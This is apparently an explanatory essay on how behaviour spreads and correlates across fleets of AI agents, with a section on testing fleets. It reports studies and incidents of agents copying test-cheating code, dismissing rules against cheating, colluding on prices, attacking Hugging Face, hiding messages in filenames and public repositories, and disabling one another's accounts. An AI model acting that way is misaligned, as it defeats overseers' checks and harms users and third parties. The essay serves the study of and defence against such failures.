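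Suppose several copies of a model share a record of submitted work. One copy can't pass its check honestly, so it submits code that cheats, and the record lists the code as accepted. Another copy looks in the record for help and finds code that passes, along with a sign that the system tolerates cheating. It cheats too, and the next copy to read the record finds two accepted cheats. The agents can spread cheating this way without intending to, just by submitting work.

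### Problems with a faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this loop. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of these ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All results here come from that model unless another is named.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited agents from changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, and it cheated if it made that test pass.

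When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. One sentence in the team instructions caused most of this cheating. It said the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it. A single-agent test with the same wording would have exposed much of the first-round cheating.

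### The effect of one accepted cheat

In later rounds, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

This gap probably overstates the effect. A problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates too, so the agents who saw cheats were often the ones most inclined to cheat anyway. Vaid removed this bias in another experiment by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

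| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's share starts at 44% rather than 4%, presumably because its agents had again read the sentence about acceptance. Even so, a single cheat had a large effect on all three models, moving most of the group. By contrast, a lone dissenter usually has little influence when agents agree on a word or an opinion.

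### Method and permission

Agents that see a cheat in the record can learn how to pass the test and can also infer that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both.

Some agents did not know how to cheat until they saw an example. When agents working alone were shown a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 that were shown none. Every agent that cheated in this experiment wrote its own code, so none simply pasted the snippet. Most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected" in the record, which would make little sense if they only wanted permission.

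Labels also affected how often agents copied a cheat. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, 68% did. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out what drove the choice. Vaid also measured, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the internal activity that appears when the model reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that labels matter.

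A stricter check helped but did not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

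A note that the test was known to be faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

When the record showed one accepted cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents cheated, and 72 of 84 still did when it showed the same cheat as their own earlier attempt. Much of what looks like peer pressure would therefore also affect a lone agent that rereads its own accepted work. Other copies matter mainly because they make it more likely that the record contains a cheat.

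### Resistant models and short-lived habits

Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. With a sample of this size, its true rate of copying on these problems could still be as high as about 3.5%. The five OpenAI models and two small open models that Vaid tested all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

Other work suggests that resistance may not be a fixed trait of one company's models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) first trained small open-weight models to cheat, then let them work with stronger commercial models. The stronger models picked up the cheating through shared code and memory. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study. The researchers noted that a model may rarely copy a cheat because it can't make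 it work. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time.

An agent's habit of cheating lasted as long as its conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that restarting agents between tasks would break the habit, unless the new agents read a record that contains the cheat.

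### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were free to do either.

When the planted honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating spread to slightly more agents when neighbours were scattered at random than when they formed tight clusters, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

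The planted cheater can't account for most of the initial 11% cheating rate, because only its six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents in the network, had seen its code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest teammates fail may therefore have started much of the cheating, which other agents then copied.

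The spread also depended on the problem. Each agent worked on only one problem, and Vaid's counts imply that four of the 12 networks had a different problem from the other eight. In those four, all 3,055 agents (counting each agent once per round) followed the rule, even though the planted agent kept cheating beside them. The rise from 11% to 30% therefore comes from a single programming problem. If the comparison between 44% and 2% pools both problems, some of the gap reflects how tempting it was to cheat on each problem rather than who an agent's neighbours were.

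### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its *reproduction number*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply this idea to agents that pick up unsafe behaviour from one another. When all the agents are alike, their formula is

R = d × q

Here *d* is the average number of times an affected agent passes its work to another agent before it recovers or someone isolates it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. If each affected agent passes work to five others and 30% of those recipients adopt the behaviour, R is 1.5.

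R is the gain of this feedback loop. When R is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last, and one initial case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself, which is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the behaviour can spread through a large part of the fleet, although it may still die out by chance while only a few agents have it. In a real fleet, the threshold can shift because the same agents meet repeatedly and the supply of unaffected agents runs out.

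If an agent cheats unprompted in one of every 10,000 tasks on average, a fleet that completes 10,000 tasks a day will have at least one such case on about 63% of days. Making unprompted cheating rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but doesn't limit their size.

Wu and colleagues tested something closer to *q* than to R by giving agents another agent's half-finished work, which was heading towards a forbidden action. Across 20 scenarios, the four main model set-ups took forbidden actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with the inherited work. Wu and colleagues warn that R can't be inferred from rates like these, which cover only one step.

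Vaid's 44% is the share of exposed agents that cheated. It is not a reproduction number either, because a share can never exceed 1 and R can. Suppose a cheater has six honest neighbours and converts 44% of them, causing about 2.6 new cases. If four of the six had already seen another cheat, or would have cheated anyway, only the other two can count towards the cheater's total, which falls to about 0.9. The same 44% is therefore consistent with both a growing outbreak and one that dies out. It also combines agents that had one cheating neighbour with agents that had several.

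A shared record makes *d* harder to control, because more agents can read a cheat after the agent that wrote it has finished. If an operator shuts down the cheating agent but leaves its work in the record, other agents can still find the cheat there.

### When warnings work

Honest agents can slow the spread if they warn their teammates early enough. When the record contained unlabelled cheats, 54 of 84 agents cheated. After an honest teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. A message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference.

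The same kind of warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when there was no label. The agents may have trusted the system's verdict over a teammate's.

The number of warnings and where they appeared also mattered. In a record with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and two after two. But when an honest agent put a note above its own code in the record instead of posting in the chat, copying hardly changed (78 of 84, compared with 81 of 84). In the large networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

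A fleet can't count on such warnings, because somebody has to notice the cheat before the automatic check accepts it, and the check usually takes seconds. Vaid recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Researchers at Google DeepMind saw cheating that they had not planted spread through a group of agents. Their study was meant to show how a large group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the automatic grader. The researchers told the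 agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be rejected.

In about an hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let unproved conjectures pass. Other agents came across the false proofs in the library while looking for useful techniques, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. In under half an hour, the group had used the flaw to pass all 34 remaining problems.

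Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine dismissed the rules outright, and five refused at first but later gave in. Another 24 objected, and the other 62 never noticed the cheat and kept working on hard proofs until the problems ran out. Because the cheat had less than half an hour to spread and most agents never knew about it, the low figure doesn't show that it spreads poorly.

Agents started cheating partly because they imitated others and partly because they were competing for problems. After watching others cheat without consequences, one agent that started cheating reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also locked permanently to whichever agent submitted first, so cheating left fewer problems for everyone else. An honest agent had less and less time to succeed, which gave it a reason to cheat even if it still thought cheating was wrong.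 This second feedback loop would have operated even if every agent had known how to cheat from the start.

The objectors audited the library, warned others, called a boycott, and asked the organisers to strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. One confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and filed a report. None of this could stop the spread, because the agents had no power to remove a proof or unlock a problem, and their complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The grader had also accepted the cheats before anyone could object, and in Vaid's experiments warnings worked worst after cheats had been accepted.

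The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The researchers argue that fixing the grader is not enough, since agents can find new flaws faster than people can repair them. They compare the library to a shared pasture or fishery, which needs graduated penalties and a way for its users to make their own rules. Cutting off communication would have slowed the cheat, but it would also have kept the objectors from discovering it, because they found the false proofs in the same library.

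### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated at OpenAI's offices, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of why so many agents took part.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The exercises' creators estimate that 30–40% of them are unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. Agents stuck on an impossible task often looked for ways to fool the scoring, and some found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model and the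 rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was very nearly a fleet in the strict sense.

Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that declined to take part and a handful that considered alerting humans, but none that did so.

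The example of peers was one reason among several. METR had AI agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tags could overlap, and the investigators did not check them closely:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' work | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
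| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents therefore thought the attack might help them pass their own task. But this belief came partly from other agents' posts, and some agents risked their own success by running experiments to gather information for the group. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to one another.

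The impossible tasks affected each copy independently and would have pushed even an isolated one to look for a cheat. The message board added a feedback loop in which each discovery drew more agents to the attack, and those agents made further discoveries. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

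The agents' effect on one another's willingness to cheat is less certain. Anderson points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' behaviour may mainly have given them a justification. This could help explain why over 90% of the board's long-standing users joined in, while only 14% of the DeepMind agents cheated. The DeepMind library was open to every agent from the start, including those with no interest in cheating. The best way to find out would have been to run the research model on the same tasks without the board, but METR had no access to the model.

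### Messages designed to spread

Other experiments suggest that agents can resist contagion quite easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. The researchers used an evolutionary search to find messages that spread well. They tested these messages by placing one "infected" agent in a team of six that shared a coding project, and in long chains where each agent briefly met the next.

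The best messages survived ten handovers in a chain with their content mostly intact. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. In the coding teams, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted a message about AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. On a mock social network, the same search found no message that spread by persuasion alone.

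The simplest and most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions warning about ideas that spread themselves. It made the agent almost immune, even to new messages the team evolved to get past the warning. Some warned agents talked the sender out of the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", and Anderson reads their results as showing that it is currently easy to mitigate.

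These results are hard to reconcile with Vaid's experiment, in which 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, unless the two kinds of contagion differ. A cheat can help an agent with its own task, whereas spreading a message about whales is a separate task. A busy agent can forget to pass on an idea, but it passes on a cheat just by submitting its work. And an agent that would distrust a message containing instructions to copy it may see nothing suspicious in a teammate's accepted code.

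The warnings were also in different places. Papadopoulos and colleagues put theirs in the agent's instructions before it interacted with anyone, while Vaid's came from a teammate in the chat, where an agent had to weigh it against the system's approval. The instructions for Vaid's agents included a rule against cheating but no warning that accepted work in the record might break it. Repeating the experiment with that warning in the instructions would show whether the defence against mind viruses also works against cheats.

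## Whether a mix of different agents is safer

A cheat has fewer ways to spread if some agents in a fleet refuse to copy it. For example, if half the recipients run on a model that never copies, a reproduction number of 1.5 falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Adding the resistant model helps, but a fleet of only that model would do better still, so the benefit comes from its better policy rather than from the mix. Whether differences among agents help in themselves depends on the feedback loop.

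### Where sameness is the cause

Some of the failures happen only when the agents are alike, such as the deadlock between two identical cars in a symmetrical scene, or the overcrowded bar when everyone relies on the same forecast.

In other loops, it hardly matters whether the agents are identical. The pumps on the water tank overshoot when their combined strength is too great for the delay. If an engineer replaces sixteen pumps of strength 0.1 with eight of 0.05 and eight of 0.15, the combined strength is still 1.6 and the level swings exactly as before. In a line of cars, the gains multiply. If the gains alternate between 1.0 and 1.2 instead of all being 1.1, each pair of cars enlarges a disturbance 1.2 times instead of 1.21 times. Mixing calms the line only if some of the cars have low gains.

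### Correlation and the size of a swing

Sameness also enlarges the random swings that a group produces. Suppose the actions of *N* agents each have variance σ², and the actions of any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the total = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The formula for attendance at the bar is a special case. With 1,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of the total is about 32σ, where σ is the standard deviation for one agent. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of agents multiplies the variance of the total by about 101 and its standard deviation by about ten, yet an observer comparing two agents would barely notice it.

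Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the variance of the average action into two parts:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents to the fleet shrinks the part of the average error's variance that comes from independent errors, but not the part that comes from shared ones. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1, averaging any number of agents reduces the variance no more than averaging ten independent agents would.

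Now divide the 1,000 agents equally among several models, and suppose that copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.1. The benefit depends on how alike the different models are:

| Models in the fleet | Typical swing if different models are independent | Typical swing if different models correlate at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 318σ | 318σ |
| 2 | 226σ | 275σ |
| 10 | 104σ | 236σ |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 226σ |

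### The monoculture argument

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants, an example of a common-cause failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest available applicant on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, that both firms do best to use, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. The first condition is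 that when two independent rankings disagree about first place, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose only one of three applicants is any good. A firm's own ranking puts that applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 55%, 25% and 20%. Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

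| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| Firm uses its own ranking | 39.1% | 40.6% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40.0% chance, compared with 40.6% when neither does. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak applicant first, the second firm has the same faulty list, whereas a separate ranking might have corrected the mistake.

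The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is therefore better evidence that shared accuracy can backfire than that it usually does.

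### Different suppliers, similar errors

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. With other features held equal, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend.

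Newer work also finds that the supplier matters little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models from nine suppliers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates:

| Task | Correlation of errors among similar models | Correlation of errors among different models |
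|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |
| Questions from several fields (Chen) | 0.53 (same supplier) | 0.46 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 (same supplier) | 0.38 |
| Judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (all Gemini) | 0.42 |

Replacing copies with different models helps slightly in the first row. By the variance formula, 30 copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators, and 30 different models to about 1.7. In the other rows, changing supplier makes almost no difference. But judges were nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.07, when one was a leading commercial model and the other a weaker open-weight model.

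Models that make independent errors on one task may not do so on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, while the errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested forecasts, the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. The errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

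Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of the problems, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on about 5% of the items, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

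A buyer can choose a somewhat better mix by comparing how models behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much structure two models' answers share by measuring how well a program could compress them together. Teams of five models chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams.

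Nearly all of these figures describe answers to fixed questions, not actions in a shared environment. Ross and colleagues came closer to testing such actions by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. More capable models were more alike in the part of their trades that did not respond to mispricing. Sharing a supplier made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

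### Mixed teams

The clearest evidence for mixing comes from *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026). Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group has to work out which of 28 countries it belongs to. In one experiment, teams of eight saw one another's guesses and one-sentence reasons in every round. The number of agents running on GPT-5.4 varied from team to team, with the rest on GPT-4o, and each mix played 30 games. The most accurate teams combined the two models.

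The two models were about equally accurate alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece of flag it was given, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that did not fit. When the evidence was weak and other agents disagreed, GPT-5.4 was more likely to consider a third country, while GPT-4o tended to choose between its own answer and theirs. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that these tendencies complement each other. Tanaka told Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, that "voting only works if the population is diverse."

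Accuracy also depended on which model had which role. In another version of the game, a manager that saw no part of the flag decided from the others' reports. GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%. Shaw reports in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* that the best arrangement was a GPT-5.4 manager with GPT-4o observers. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from their game, and 30 games per mix are too few to identify the best ratio with much confidence.

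*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on more realistic tasks. In one task, an agent wrote code and four others reviewed it over five rounds. Review cut security flaws by up to half overall, but some kinds of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use. Many models missed several of these flaws, such as unsafe web redirects. Using different models for the writer and the reviewers did not remove the problem, and mixed teams did not stop bias from spreading in a hiring task.

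The two results are compatible. Mixing models can help when one detects what another misses, as in the flag game, but it can't correct a mistake that they all make.

### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost.

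When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public price board.

The board is a shared environment, and matching prices on it creates a feedback loop. If one seller cuts its price and the others follow, that seller gains no customers, so sellers learn that undercutting is unprofitable. This loop can keep prices steady at customers' expense, so an operator who looked only for large price swings would miss it.

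Anthropic presents the result as an example of agents acting alike, but it reports no comparison with a mixed group. Any seller that can read the board can match a price, so different models might well do the same. Equal prices do not prove collusion either, since fierce competition would also make prices equal, near cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not give the prices the agents reached without the private channel.

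### What mixing costs

Johnson's experiment with seven agents is the main evidence that model diversity can increase overload. But calibrated random choice, rather than copies of a language model, did better when places were scarce.

Using different models did not always make the agents act differently. In a typical run with two places, the agents split within about 50 rounds into two opposing factions of three, with one agent on its own. One of the two OPT models joined the Pythia models instead of the other OPT model because its starting disposition was closer to theirs. With two places, the factions lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points, since three agents moving together cause smaller swings than seven.

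Mixing agents also requires more testing. A fleet with one policy has one kind of encounter to test, a copy meeting a copy, but a fleet with five policies has 15, including encounters between copies of the same policy. Updating one of the five changes five of the 15. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that operators should remeasure the correlation between models after every update. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that diversity may somewhat reduce consistency and efficiency.

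A second model may also be worse at the job. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. The weaker judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were useful because they made different errors, but more independent evidence did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

Finally, different agents may follow rules that conflict, as in Austin, where robotaxis from three companies blocked one another. Copies of one model can also obstruct one another if their instructions conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable one another's accounts and shut down one another's processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce,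 but with two older models most ended by force or were never settled.

### Which differences matter

Random choice works best when it doesn't matter which agent does what, such as which robotaxis charge first or which of two cars reverses. It helps little when there is a right answer and all the agents miss it. In the estimation study, one model's repeated guesses scattered independently around its usual answer to each question, so averaging them removed the scatter but not the error in the usual answer. Ganesh and colleagues likewise found that rerunning their teams with new random seeds changed the scores and the code but not the pattern of failures.

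Staggering agents' start times can help when they would otherwise act before they could see one another's choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. With staggered starts, later agents could have seen that the name was taken. But staggering doesn't reduce the delay in a measurement that agents rely on.

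Differences in information can help even when every agent runs on the same model. In flag-game groups made up only of GPT-4o agents, roughly 30% of the groups of four agreed on a wrong country. None of the groups of 32 did, because their agents had together seen more of the flag. But larger groups also disagreed more, and over half of the groups of 128 ended up split between rival answers.

Shared false information can undo the benefit of mixing models. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which every trader read comments that wrongly described the asset as overvalued. When all the traders were copies of one language model, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers did not test a mixed market, but they divided the agents' deviations into a part shared within a model family, a part caused by shared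 circumstances, and a part unique to each agent. Mixing removes only the first part, so if each part contributes a third of the variance, the correlation between two agents falls from 2/3 for copies of one model to 1/3 for different models.

Different prompts can make copies behave differently at first, but discussion can reduce the difference. Ganesh and colleagues gave each copy its own role, such as checking security or readability, but the variance of the reviewers' scores still fell by about half or more over five rounds in most settings. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the same agents lost more variety of opinion when they talked in groups than when they worked alone. Having reviewers record their judgements before seeing anyone else's would preserve the initial variety, but it can't remove biases they already share.

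Adding a different model helps if it responds differently in the situation that causes the trouble. Whether the models come from different companies is a poor guide to this. The two models that complemented each other in the flag game both came from OpenAI, and leading judges from rival companies shared as many errors as judges from the same company.

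## How to test a fleet before and during deployment

Operators have to test agents together to find out how a fleet will behave. Suppliers' names and tests of each agent alone are poor guides to what a mix of agents will do.

Suppose a company plans to run 200 delivery robots with the same software in one warehouse. The robots follow one another down narrow aisles, share 40 chargers and call a small help desk when they get stuck. The company could test them in six steps, which combine methods from the experiments on traffic, drones and language models:

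| Step | What to measure | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| List what the copies share | How many robots depend on each item | Common-cause failures, and places where a loop could form |
| Measure one agent's response to others | Gain | A disturbance that grows from agent to agent |
| Simulate copies together and raise *N* | Overload rate, deadlocks, spread per case | Overcorrection, crowding, blocking, contagion |
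| Apply one shock to all of them | Backlog, recovery time | An overload that outlasts its cause |
| Repeat whole runs | Share of runs that fail | Rare collective failures |
| Release in stages | The same measures, with preset limits | Loops that the simulation left out |

### From one robot to a full warehouse

The list of shared things should include the aisles, the chargers and the help desk's queue, any of which can carry a feedback loop. It should also include the wireless network, because a network failure would stop every robot at once.

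The list is harder to write for language-model agents, because they may find channels that nobody intended. Anderson reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent built a hidden message board out of filenames in a system for distributing software packages. A tester therefore has to check everything that one agent can write and another can read.

Next, an engineer makes one robot slow down by a set amount and measures how much the robot behind it slows, to see whether the gain is above 1. The response may depend on how many other robots are nearby, so the engineer should repeat the measurement in light and heavy traffic. The equivalent test for coding agents is to show an agent other agents' work and count how often it copies a cheat. Vaid has called for tests that show agents their peers' graded work.

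The company can then simulate 1, 2, 5, 10 and eventually 400 robots in the same warehouse. Going past the planned fleet of 200 shows how close that fleet is to its limit. At each size, the company should also give the same jobs to the same number of robots, each alone in its own simulated warehouse. Any trouble that also appears there does not come from interaction between robots.

How trouble grows with fleet size *N* is a clue to its cause. When the fleet doubles, independent errors double and deadlocks between pairs roughly quadruple. A loop with a threshold may cause no trouble at 150 robots and constant trouble at 160.

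Measuring contagion requires a separate comparison between runs with a planted cheat and runs without one, because some agents would cheat anyway. If 30 runs with one planted cheat each lead to a total of 54 other cheats in the next round, and 30 runs without one lead to 18, then each planted cheat causes (54 − 18)/30, or 1.2, extra cheats on average. Because this is above 1, the cheating could keep growing, at least until few honest agents are left.

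### One shock for every copy

A fleet can run smoothly for months and still be unable to recover from a large disturbance. To test this, the company could cut the simulated wireless network for one minute, then two, then five, and record how long the help desk's backlog takes to clear each time. The recovery time may rise steeply near the limit of what the fleet can recover from, as it did in the illustrative queue of robotaxis waiting for help, so it can give a warning before the fleet fails completely.

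A shock can be a legitimate order as well as a fault. Under California's new rules, an emergency official can declare an area off limits to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it, according to the California DMV news release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a hundred robotaxis receive the same instruction at the same moment, they may all head for the same two exits and form a queue, which a test of one car leaving the area would not show.

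### Why the run is the unit of evidence

If 1,000 agents work together for a day and no jam forms, the day counts as one observation of the collective outcome, not 1,000, because the agents shared one environment. It still gives plenty of evidence about mistakes that each agent makes independently.

Suppose a fleet fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

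(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The approximation works once *n* is about 30 or more, and the exact figures are:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester who saw no failures in one run of 1,000 agents, and counted each agent as a trial, would report a failure rate below 0.3%. But the run is a single trial, so it only rules out rates above 95%. The same caution applies to incidents. Waymo's cars stopped many times during San Francisco's power cut, but together those stops are one observation of how the fleet copes with a large power cut.

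Runs also have to be independent and varied. Vaid's 12 large networks covered only two programming problems, so they are weak evidence about other problems. Agents can also carry something over from one run to the next. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents from other runs. OpenAI once wiped its agents' message board without noticing it was there, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Testers should therefore reset everything the agents can write to between runs, and check that the agents have not found somewhere else to write.

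Recording only whether a run failed discards information about recovery time. The company learns more if the help desk recovers within 12 minutes in all 30 runs than if it takes over an hour to recover in four of them, but both results would be recorded as 30 successes.

### Adding agents a few at a time

Operators often expand by doubling, which can carry a fleet straight past its limit. The pumps on the water tank show how. With the same strength and delay as before, the swings in the water level change with the number of pumps as follows:

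| Pumps | Size of each swing compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 12 | 43% |
| 14 | 71% |
| 16 | 105% |

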